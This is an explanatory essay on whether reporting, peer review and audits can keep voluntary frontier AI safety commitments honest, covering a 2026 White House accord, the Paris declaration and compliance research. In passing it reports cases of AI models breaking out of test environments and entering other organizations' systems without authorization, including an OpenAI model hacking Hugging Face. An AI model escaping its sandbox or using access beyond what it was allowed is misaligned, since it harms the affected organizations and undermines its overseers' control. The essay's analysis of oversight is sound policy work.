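# Can reporting and peer review without enforcement keep frontier AI safety commitments honest?

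## The promises AI developers have made and three ways of checking them

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary AI safety agreement that President Donald Trump and executives of six American technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and press coverage uses both names. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026) that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general rather than for a future machine.

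The accord is one of several voluntary commitments that frontier AI developers have made since 2023. Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary commitment is a public promise about conduct that no law requires them to make. These promises come without enforcement, meaning that no body has the power to penalize a breach, such as with a fine, a ban or exclusion, although some laws now cover part of the same ground. Governments have often lacked that power in fields such as human rights, bribery and nuclear safety, and have relied on regular reports that experts, fellow members or complainants examine. It is an open question whether the same methods can produce honest commitments from AI developers. An honest commitment is a promise that the company keeps, or whose breach it discloses promptly and accurately.

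### The White House accord

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The sixth signatory was Elon Musk, but reports differ on which company he signed for. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026), a wire report that reproduces most of the text, lists xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists SpaceX, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists "SpaceXAI". All three names refer to the same AI business, since SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and many reporters kept the older name.

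The signatories promised "four layers of controls and audits". The first is internal controls, with which a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) during training and after release. These controls are meant to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and to keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The third is an external audit, in which an outside body checks the company's statements against evidence it has inspected. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), this body may be an "auditor or evaluator" and must judge whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The fourth is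 an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company deals with the problems they raise.

Recent testing incidents prompted the clause on hacking. Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

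The commitments carry no penalties, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would catch people who misuse models, but Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving the public. The signatories and the administration disagree about how much the accord settles. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read as a claim that the job was done. The accord's text leaves this open, allowing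 that "laws or regulations" may make sense in time and committing the companies regardless.

The September text had no dates. In October the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work, told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on a timetable, which the White House published the same evening.

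| Layer of the accord | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| Internal team | Form the team | – |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | – |
| Board committee | – | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance |

The only step in the auditor's row is hiring. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company that signs a contract on 30 December has met its deadline even if the auditor doesn't start until the summer. The board's obligation is weaker still, since the companies only "aim" to hold the meeting. The dates are also in an odd order, because the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the one for the minimum standards that an auditor might test against.

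A larger gap is that none of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or show them to the government or the other signatories. Reports go from the control teams and auditors to the company's own board committee, so the people best placed to know if a company breaks its promise are its employees, the auditors it pays and its board members. The companies did agree to meet regularly, but to work out standards and best practices, not to examine one another's conduct.

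### Earlier and parallel promises

The accord is the second set of voluntary commitments from the White House. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced promises by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Others joined later. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test models for dangerous behavior before release, to share information about risks, to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. They set no common deadline or format for showing that they had kept these promises. Researchers later scored the companies using public evidence, and the scores varied widely.

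In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries, including China and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These asked for a document. Each company was to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, in time for the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they had set themselves. From then on an outsider could at least check one thing without anyone's help, namely whether the framework existed on the day. (The G7's Hiroshima process, which began in 2023, added a voluntary reporting framework alongside.)

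The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) followed on 9 November 2026, six weeks after the White House accord. Nine heads of state or government signed it, from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both documents. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX did not sign the Paris declaration, and neither did the United States.

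The declaration's commitments vary in strength from clause to clause. Developers "commit" to disclosing the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models. They also commit to "support" independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that turned every evaluator away could argue that it had kept that promise. No signatory commits to reporting any specific incidents. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements, agreeing how to classify incidents, and sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents and failures of control, and they will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The firmest promise to people inside the companies comes from governments, which undertake to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential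 channels.

Signatories to the Paris declaration also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardized format and to build a public repository for them. That would go well beyond the White House accord, which lets companies keep their findings private. But the declaration sets no deadlines, even for its promise to disclose known risks. The accord has had deadlines since December, including a fixed date for hiring an auditor.

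### Ways of checking a promise

Almost every system of monitoring without penalties starts with self-reporting, in which a state or company regularly describes how it is carrying out its own commitments, much as a patient keeps a food diary for a dietitian. Self-reporting is inexpensive and draws on the party that knows most, but it depends on the honesty of a party that has a reason to leave out its failures. Self-reporting alone therefore checks very little, and the three methods that follow each involve someone else.

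In expert committee review, independent specialists examine a self-report in public, question the reporter and publish recommendations. Many universities review their departments in a similar way. The department writes an assessment of itself, and a panel of scholars from other universities reads it, spends two days asking difficult questions and issues a list of recommended changes. The panel cannot close the department, but it can make the head of department explain to experts in the subject why a problem from the last review has recurred. Expert committees often also read shadow reports, which outside groups submit to correct or supplement the official account.

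Peer review here means that members of a group examine each other's conduct against commitments they have all made. Organic growers in some local associations certify each other this way. They inspect a neighbor's fields, check the shed for pesticide and know that the neighbor will inspect their farm next season. Peers understand the work and can recognize excuses they have probably used themselves. That shared experience may also make them lenient with each other, and among AI developers the peers are commercial rivals with secrets to protect.

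A complaint procedure lets an affected person, employee or group allege a specific breach and get a finding. For example, when a patient complains to a health ombudsman that a hospital ignored a test result, the ombudsman investigates that case and replies in writing. Unlike reports and reviews, which follow a schedule and cover what the reporter or reviewers thought to include, a complaint can arrive at any time and raise something they left out. But this only works if someone knows of the breach and dares to speak up.

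An external audit like the one the accord requires can support any of these methods. An expert panel or a group of peers usually relies on the reporter's written account and its answers to questions, whereas an auditor examines the logs and test records. The audit is the accord's third layer and the only one in which anyone from outside the company examines anything. Trump told reporters that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", according to Duball. If he is right, the audit is also the hardest layer to carry out.

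### Three questions that people run together

In the food diary example, the dietitian may want to know whether the diary is accurate, whether the patient kept to the diet, and whether the patient's health is improving. A patient can record every lapse and still not be keeping to the diet, and even one who follows it exactly may get no better because it is the wrong diet.

Checking an AI developer's promise involves three separate questions: whether the developer's report is true, whether it kept the promise, and whether the technology is safer. Compliance concerns only the second question. It means that conduct matches the commitment, whether or not the commitment caused it. Effectiveness concerns the third, and is the degree to which a commitment and its monitoring reduce the harm they are aimed at. People who praise or dismiss voluntary commitments often have evidence about one of these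 questions and draw a conclusion about another.

If all six companies announce on 2 January 2027 that they met the deadline for hiring an auditor, and all six announcements are accurate, then the reports are true and every company has kept this part of the promise. But nobody has yet learned whether any model is less likely to break into a hospital's computers than it was in September. If a company instead announces that day that it missed the deadline, and explains why, it has failed to comply, but its commitment is honest for the time being because it told the truth about the failure. A ranking based only on who had hired an auditor would put that company last despite its honesty.

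Incident reports are even harder to interpret, because a rising count can mean opposite things. Anthropic's four disclosed break-ins could mean that its models are unusually reckless, or that it searched its records more thoroughly than other companies did. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, may not have looked, or may have found some and kept quiet. An outsider cannot distinguish these cases by the number of disclosures alone, so someone has to examine the underlying records before the count can be evidence about safety, or even about candor.

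Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official whom Huamani and Chan interviewed, proposed judging AI as people judge airlines, by whether they run on time and have not crashed "in who knows how long". This test addresses the last question and works well for aviation, where crashes are visible and investigators establish their causes. It works less well where the feared event is rare and has not happened yet. A reviewer then has to judge safety from precautions and near misses, which requires true reports. The first question therefore comes first in practice, although its answer alone is worth little to the public.

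### Why anyone complies without force

Scholars of international law have argued for decades about why states keep promises that nobody can force them to keep. Their three main explanations also apply to companies, and each implies that a reviewer should do something different.

On the first account, which weighs costs and benefits, a company keeps a promise when breaking it would cost more. Let *c* be the cost of keeping the promise, *p* the chance that outsiders discover a breach, and *L* the company's loss if they do. The company keeps the promise when *c* < *pL*. Without fines, *L* consists of lost customers, wary investors, departing staff, lawsuits and a greater chance of binding legislation. Suppose that keeping a promise costs $40 million and exposure would cost $100 million. If the chance of discovery is one in five, the expected loss is $20 million and the company breaks the promise.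 If monitoring raises the chance to one in two, the expected loss is $50 million and the company keeps it. But raising *p* makes no difference when *L* is too small. If exposure would cost only $10 million, the company would break the promise even if discovery were certain.

By the same arithmetic, a company that has already broken its promise will confess if doing so costs less than *pL*. In the example with even odds, the public response to the confession would have to cost the company less than $50 million. If the public treats companies that confess as harshly as those that get caught, few will confess.

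On this account, we should expect companies to keep the easy promises and slant their reports about the demanding ones. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance with a treaty often means it required little more than its members would have done anyway, and that deeper cooperation needs penalties. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made a similar argument about the accord, telling NPR, in remarks Duball quotes, that only "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Jensen Huang said at the White House that "Safety is how trust is earned". His reply, in effect, is that *L* is already large, because a company that loses trust also loses sales.

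A second account, which Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out in the 1990s, attributes most treaty breaches to ambiguous text, a lack of means, or promises that take longer to carry out than anyone allowed for. They observed that states seldom decide to violate a treaty. The remedy is then to find out what went wrong, clarify the rule and help the state comply. On this account, penalties add little and may teach states to hide their difficulties. If this is right, monitoring without enforcement should work fairly well for AI commitments, provided reviewers ask why a developer fell short as well as whether it did. Failures should be most common where the wording is vague or the technique is immature.

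The accord's wording is ambiguous. It does not define "robust" controls or say whose intention counts in "operating as intended". Lack of money would be a poor excuse for these signatories to break their commitments, since Basu cites reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Lack of knowledge is a more plausible excuse, because methods for controlling the newest models are imperfect and there is no settled profession of AI auditors to hire from.

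The third account is persuasion, in which people keep a promise because they have come to think they should. In 1997 the legal scholar Harold Koh described how this can happen to governments. Officials deal with one another repeatedly, argue over what a rule means, and eventually absorb it into their own law and routines. Breaking it then feels improper and is also inconvenient. The phrase "morally binding" appeals to this mechanism, whether or not Trump meant it to. On this account, questioning matters more than publicity. Change should be slow, come through engineers, lawyers and safety staff more than through chief executives, and last after the reviewers leave. On the cost account, by contrast, conduct should get worse as soon as people stop paying attention.

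Recent events do not settle which account is right. The Anthropic incidents began with test environments that let models reach the internet, which looks like a failure of capacity. OpenAI's case looks different, because people in the company knew of the risk and some of them wanted to act on it. Duball relates a New York Times report, based on company emails, that staff had raised concerns about model cybersecurity months before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the report, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Putting speed ahead of security is roughly what one would expect from the cost account, though the staff who objected are also the people through whom persuasion is supposed to work.

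The disagreement affects what a reviewer does. Suppose one of the six companies has no auditor on 1 January 2027. A reviewer who thinks companies keep promises to avoid the consequences of breaking them will publish its name that morning, so that customers and investors can react. One who suspects the company lacked the means to comply will first ask whether any qualified firm was available, and perhaps help to find one. One who relies on persuasion will ask the responsible executive to explain the lapse to the other five signatories. These responses interfere with each other. An executive who expects the answer to appear in the newspapers has little reason to be frank, and a company that can count on a patient, private hearing has less reason to hire an auditor quickly.

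## How to judge whether monitoring changed behavior

Monitoring works if states or companies behave better than they would have without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done without it, so researchers have to estimate it, usually by comparing signatories with non-signatories or the years after signing with the years before. Both comparisons can overstate or understate the effect of monitoring.

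### Who signs

Suppose ten AI developers sign a safety commitment and ten others do not. An outside group scores all twenty on a hundred-point safety scale, once before the signing and again two years later.

| Average safety score | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten signatories | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Ten non-signatories | 40 | 48 | +8 |
| Gap | 20 | 22 | +2 |

Suppose signatories' scores rise from 60 to 70 over two years, while the scores of developers that promised nothing rise from 40 to 48. The estimated effect of signing is the difference between the two gains, (70 − 60) − (48 − 40) = 2 points. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. A signatory could truthfully announce that signatories score 22 points higher than everyone else, but 20 of those points are a selection effect, because the developers that signed were already better performers. The signatories'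 10-point gain is misleading too, because the other developers gained 8 points without signing, perhaps because customers had begun to ask for security tests.

Even the 2-point estimate assumes that the signatories would also have gained 8 points if they had never signed. That may be false. A company that has just decided to double its safety team will find it easy to sign a safety commitment, and its score would have risen anyway. The estimate also depends on how gains are compared. The non-signatories improved by 20 percent. If the signatories would have done the same without signing, they would have reached 72, so signing lowered their score by 2 points. If companies instead tend to close the same share of their distance from a perfect score, the signatories would have reached only about 65, and signing added nearly 5 points. Scores from several years before the signing help to choose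 between these readings, since two groups that had been gaining the same number of points each year would probably have gone on doing so.

If the commitment led customers to expect more of every developer, some of the non-signatories' improvement came from it too, and comparing them with signatories understates its effect. Also, with only ten companies in a group, one company can account for the whole difference. If nine signatories and all the non-signatories gained 8 points each, and the tenth signatory gained 28, the signatories' average gain would be 10, and the 2-point difference between the groups would come entirely from that one company.

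Poor performers may also join a program to deflect criticism, as heavier polluters did in the chemical industry's voluntary program. This selection makes membership look useless or harmful in a simple comparison of members with nonmembers, even if membership helps.

### Promises that ask for little

States choose what to promise, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break. For this reason, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the high compliance rates that defenders of voluntary agreements often cite, but rejected the conclusion that treaties work mostly without penalties. Chayes and Chayes had relied on such rates to argue for that conclusion.

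They illustrate the point with a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts the mistakes. Her own orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, but she hears few mistakes in either district, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

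The "depth of cooperation" corresponds to the difficulty of the music. It is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it roughly by comparing the treaty's requirements with either practice at the time of signing or the trend up to then. These comparisons can give different results. If a developer let outsiders test four of its ten models last year and six this year, and promises eight for next year, the promise adds two models to current practice but nothing beyond the trend.

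Some well-known agreements were shallow by this measure. The SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals that people credit to the Montreal Protocol came before countries ratified it. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty, which the great powers negotiated after the First World War, was very ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and Japan cheated systematically and often in secret.

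A model of tariff agreements shows why deeper promises should need stronger penalties. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to equal cuts. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In Downs and colleagues' example, a threat to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even a threat to end it forever sustains a cut of only about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose.

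They acknowledge apparent exceptions. The START treaty cut American and Soviet warheads by 40 percent and had no provisions for enforcement. They answer that the Soviet system then collapsed, so nobody can tell how many weapons it would have built without the treaty. This is reasonable, but it exposes a weakness in their argument. Judging an agreement's depth requires guessing what would have happened without it, and a determined critic can always guess that the members would have behaved well anyway. The argument doesn't prove that unenforced promises are useless, but it does prove that a compliance rate alone is poor evidence that they work. For example, a company that already had outside evaluators under contract in September 2026 could meet the White House accord's deadline for hiring an auditor without changing anything.

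### Better detection and a worse record

The number of recorded incidents is the number that happened multiplied by the share that someone detected, so it can rise even when fewer incidents happen. Suppose a developer's models break out of their test environments 40 times in a year and its staff notice one case in ten, so the company reports 4 incidents. The next year, an auditor starts reading the logs. The true number falls to 20, but the auditor catches 60 percent of them, so the company reports 12, three times as many as the year before.

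The number of recorded incidents can also rise because definitions change. If reviewers start counting attempted breakouts as incidents, the total rises even if the models behave as before. Anyone who judges monitoring by the number of violations it uncovers may conclude that it is failing when it has begun to work.

### The dispute over human rights treaties

All three problems appear in a long scholarly debate over whether human rights treaties do any good. For *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) collected records on 166 countries from 1960 to 1999, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in parliament. To measure torture, a researcher working with her read the US State Department's annual human rights reports for 1985 to 1998 and rated each country from 1 (little or no torture) to 5 (widespread torture).

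Lower scores are better on both measures. Countries that had ratified the UN Convention Against Torture averaged only slightly better on torture than countries that had not, at 2.70 compared with 2.76. The gap was wider for civil liberties, where parties to the main UN treaty on civil and political rights averaged 3.77 and other countries averaged 4.66.

Hathaway then tested whether countries that ratified did better than their other characteristics would predict. She controlled for wealth, democracy, war, population and the previous year's rating, among other things. Most versions of her statistical model also included a time trend and a separate term for each country to absorb lasting national differences. None of the worldwide treaties was reliably associated with better ratings, and two were sometimes associated with worse ones. Those two results were fragile, since the one for the Genocide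 Convention was statistically significant only with the country terms and the one for the Convention Against Torture only without them. Full democracies that ratified did better than expected on some measures, though not on torture.

Hathaway's figures also contain a probable case of selection. Under Article 21 of the torture convention, a state can agree to let other states file complaints against it. States that had agreed averaged 2.06 on the torture scale, and the rest averaged 2.85. The gap disappeared once she added her controls. The most likely explanation is that governments with little torture to hide were more willing to face complaints.

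Hathaway suggested that ratification might do harm because it is also a public statement. If nobody checks a government's conduct closely, it gets credit for the statement and faces less pressure to make difficult changes. She was cautious about this conclusion because abusive governments might be more inclined to ratify, or outsiders might learn more about abuses in countries that had ratified. She doubted the second explanation, partly because the State Department seemed to go easier on countries that had just ratified. She also allowed that treaties might improve conduct everywhere, including in countries that never joined, which a comparison between the two groups cannot detect.

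Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, questioned the ratings, arguing that monitors such as Amnesty International and the State Department now look harder for abuse, look in more places and classify more acts as abuse. The State Department's section on torture in Guatemala grew from 329 words in 1981 to 3,669 in 2001. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights announced that it might in future classify some acts as torture that it had previously put in a milder category. If monitors become stricter, governments can improve while their ratings stay flat.

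To correct for this, Fariss combined thirteen measures of repression. Eight came from the monitors' reports, which nobody revises after publication. The other five recorded mass killings and political executions, and their compilers update them as new evidence emerges. He used these five as a fixed baseline and let the standard behind the other eight shift from year to year.

In his model, every country has a true level of respect for rights each year, θ, which nobody observes directly. The probability that a source gives the country rating *k* or a worse one is

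F(αₖ − βθ)

where F is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The term β describes how closely the source follows the truth, and αₖ is the cutoff for the rating. Earlier measures in effect assumed that the cutoffs stayed the same. Fariss let them move for the eight report-based ratings.

In an invented case with β = 1, a country with θ = 1 has a 27 percent chance of getting the worst rating if the cutoff for that rating is 0. Years later, θ has risen to 1.5, but monitors have become stricter and the cutoff is now 1. The chance of the worst rating has risen to 38 percent, even though the country treats people better than before.

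The model with moving cutoffs fitted the data better than the one with fixed cutoffs. It estimated that the world's average respect for rights improved steadily after a low point in the 1970s, while the fixed-cutoff model showed little change over the decades. The cutoffs for political imprisonment did not drift, which supports Fariss's explanation because political prisoners were Amnesty's original concern and it had documented them consistently from the start.

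He then ran the same regression on both sets of scores, controlling for democracy, income, population and the previous year's score. Countries that had ratified the torture convention showed less respect for rights under the old scores but more under the corrected ones. The difference between the two estimates was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.004), but the evidence that the positive estimate differed from zero was weak (p < 0.098, when the usual threshold is 0.05). Fariss's 2017 follow-up, *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, found a positive relationship for UN human rights treaties more generally that held across a variety of measures and models.

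Fariss's correction seriously weakens the claim that treaties backfire, but it does not establish that they work. He noted that his regressions were not designed to identify causes, since governments that respect rights may simply be more willing to ratify. His benchmark is also open to question because it covers only the most extreme violence. If governments killed fewer people but tortured as many as before, his method would attribute the unchanged torture ratings to stricter monitors and wrongly show a decline in torture.

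More importantly for anyone designing a review system, both scholars compared countries that had ratified with countries that had not, so neither tested whether reporting and review made a difference among those that had ratified. A later study of the UN's torture committee was designed to test this.

AI developers could avoid some of this trouble by keeping their test logs. An auditor with a better detection tool could then run it on both the old and new logs and compare the two years fairly, whereas human rights monitors cannot go back to 1981 and inspect Guatemala's prisons by today's standards. Break-ins discovered by outside victims provide another check, since finding them does not depend on how hard the developer looks.

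### Four outcomes that pass for success

Studies of monitoring measure at least four things: reports filed, recommendations accepted, rules changed and conduct changed. For example, reviewers might ask a developer to disconnect its test environments from the internet. The developer could file its report on time, accept the recommendation, rewrite its security policy and disconnect the machines, or it could stop after any of the first three steps.

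Reports are the easiest thing to count, but states often fail to file them on time. According to figures that Hathaway cites, UN human rights bodies had considered 1,613 reports by about 2000, while another 1,203 were overdue. Seventy-one percent of the states in the treaties had at least one overdue report. A high filing rate would therefore be an achievement, but a report filed on time can still be empty or false.

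Acceptance rates have the same flaw as compliance rates, because they depend on how much reviewers ask for. If a company accepts nine recommendations to "consider strengthening" something and rejects one to delay a release, its acceptance rate is 90 percent.

New rules are better evidence, since someone had to write and approve them, but they may never be put into practice. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) argues that governments often ratify treaties as window dressing and let their practice diverge from their policy. It also argues that the growing legitimacy of human rights gave civil society groups a way to improve governments' conduct, so even an empty promise might be useful to those groups.

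The public cares about whether conduct changed, which is the hardest thing to measure. Hathaway measured it and set aside whether states had filed reports or passed laws. Even so, an average can hide which states changed. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui pointed out in *Justice Lost* (2007) that the more hopeful studies had found gains in democratic or democratizing countries, which left open whether treaties restrain the most repressive governments. Similarly, review might improve AI companies that were already careful and have no effect on the most reckless one.

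AI developers may change their conduct without reducing harm, just as a patient may keep to the wrong diet and get no healthier. This is a bigger problem for AI than for human rights, where ending torture itself reduces harm.

### A checklist for grading claims

1. **Outcome.** Did reports, accepted recommendations, rules or conduct improve? Give credit only for the one that the study measured.
2. **Comparison.** What happened over the same period to similar companies or states that nobody monitored?
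3. **Starting point.** Were the members already ahead, or already improving faster, before they joined?
4. **Depth.** How far did the promise go beyond what members were doing, or were on course to do?
5. **Yardstick.** Did the definitions, or the effort that went into finding breaches, change along the way?
6. **Monitoring or membership.** Did the study compare members that went through review with members that did not, or only members with outsiders?
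7. **Fragility.** Does the result survive if one member drops out of the data, or if the researcher makes a different but equally reasonable choice of method?

A claim deserves a high grade if it concerns conduct and all the other questions about it have good answers, but few claims will meet that standard. A claim deserves a middling grade if it has a sensible comparison group and a consistent measure but there is some doubt about who chose to join. A claim that rests only on a filing, acceptance or compliance rate deserves a low grade, however close the rate is to 100 percent.

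## Writing commitments that can be shown to be broken

A reviewer can find a breach only if the promise rules something out. If a company promises to publish test results within 30 days of releasing a model, it has broken that promise if the results are still unpublished after 31 days. A promise to take testing seriously is compatible with any amount of testing, so no one can show that the company broke it. Expert questioning, peer review and audits cannot solve this problem, because they compare conduct with a standard and the promise doesn't contain one. Before anyone signs, a drafter should be able to describe an event that would break the promise and name someone who could see it.

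### Turning eight promises into thirty questions

The eight commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House did not specify how much would be enough to meet them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found this when they tried to score all sixteen signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments covered red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses), information sharing, the security of model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-generated sound and images, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on society's "greatest challenges".

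The researchers took phrases word for word from the text and turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, between two and seven for each commitment. In the seventh commitment, for example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. This became four indicators. The first, whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, still needed interpreting, so the researchers awarded the point if a company identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection earned the point.

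Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, making 480 judgments each. They used only material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 judgments, or 75.6 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Two people who each answered yes at random 53 percent of the time would agree on about half, so the scorers got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. They attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. Before companies sign a commitment, its drafters could do the same exercise by giving the text to two careful readers and rewriting every clause on which they disagree.

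OpenAI scored best, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3 percent. Apple scored worst, with 13.3 percent. The average was 53.3 percent according to the results in the published conference paper, although its abstract gives 54 and other versions give 52 or 53. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent in one place, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.)

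Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. The average for labeling AI-generated sound and images was 92.2 percent, partly because companies that made no such models got the points automatically. All sixteen companies got the point for joining an information-sharing forum because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. Only seven got the point for a forum that shares information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

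The scores probably also reflect a selection effect. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0 percent and the September signatories 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the promises better. Since nobody scored the companies before they signed, the study cannot show whether signing changed anything.

### Silence and noncompliance

The main objection to the study is that it scores what companies disclose, not what they do. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, so a zero can mean either that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Companies have a decent reason not to disclose how they protect model weights, because the details could help a thief.

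Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company publicly met each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves. That is a good answer for a basic question, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, which only Anthropic disclosed, but a weaker one for more detailed questions. The 17 percent average shows that an outsider relying on the publications of the other eleven companies could not tell whether their weights were protected.

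The scores can also make companies look better than they are, because the researchers accepted the companies' own documents and excluded leaks and press reports. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming. But a year after the first promises, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported a whistleblower's account that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Both the score and the account can be correct, since the promise did not specify how much testing was enough. Similarly, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

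For these reasons, the scores are better evidence about the promises than about the companies. They are also nearly two years old and cover neither the Seoul commitments nor the 2026 accord. The team published its evidence and reasons for all 480 scores, so anyone who repeats the scoring can compare the same companies on the same questions.

### How a promise escapes checking

Vague verbs are the most common problem. The 2023 signatories promised rewards for outsiders who find flaws in their systems, but Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, told Transformer that even a program excluding many problems with the models "arguably complies". Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI had broken this promise because its program excluded problems with its models, but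 Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for it. OpenAI may have changed the program between the two assessments, or the assessors may have read the same words differently. A drafter could have prevented the dispute by listing which kinds of flaws must qualify for a reward.

Verbs such as "aim", "strive" and "work toward" are worse, because a company that uses them breaks its promise only if it never tried. A company whose board committee first meets in June can still say it aimed for the accord's January date.

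**Thresholds** cause a different problem when the company both sets them and decides whether it has crossed them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Anthropic decides whether each condition is met. A model is highly capable if the company determines that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In April 2026 Anthropic took part of the decision about outside review away from management by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers.

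Even a company that wants to apply its threshold fairly may struggle to do so. According to its online version history, Anthropic (2026) decided on 10 February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic added that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Despite this decision, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold and the one above it with a single threshold at the higher level.

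One remedy is to reverse the default, so that the stronger safeguards apply unless the company publishes, by a fixed date, a case that the model is below the threshold. Outsiders can see whether that document exists, and experts can challenge its reasoning. Anthropic says it did something similar when it applied safeguards as a precaution because it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. A named test with a fixed pass mark would be easier to check, but newer models may soon make it useless. In 2024, Anthropic gave up on specifying its tests in advance because such tests might miss new risks or raise false alarms.

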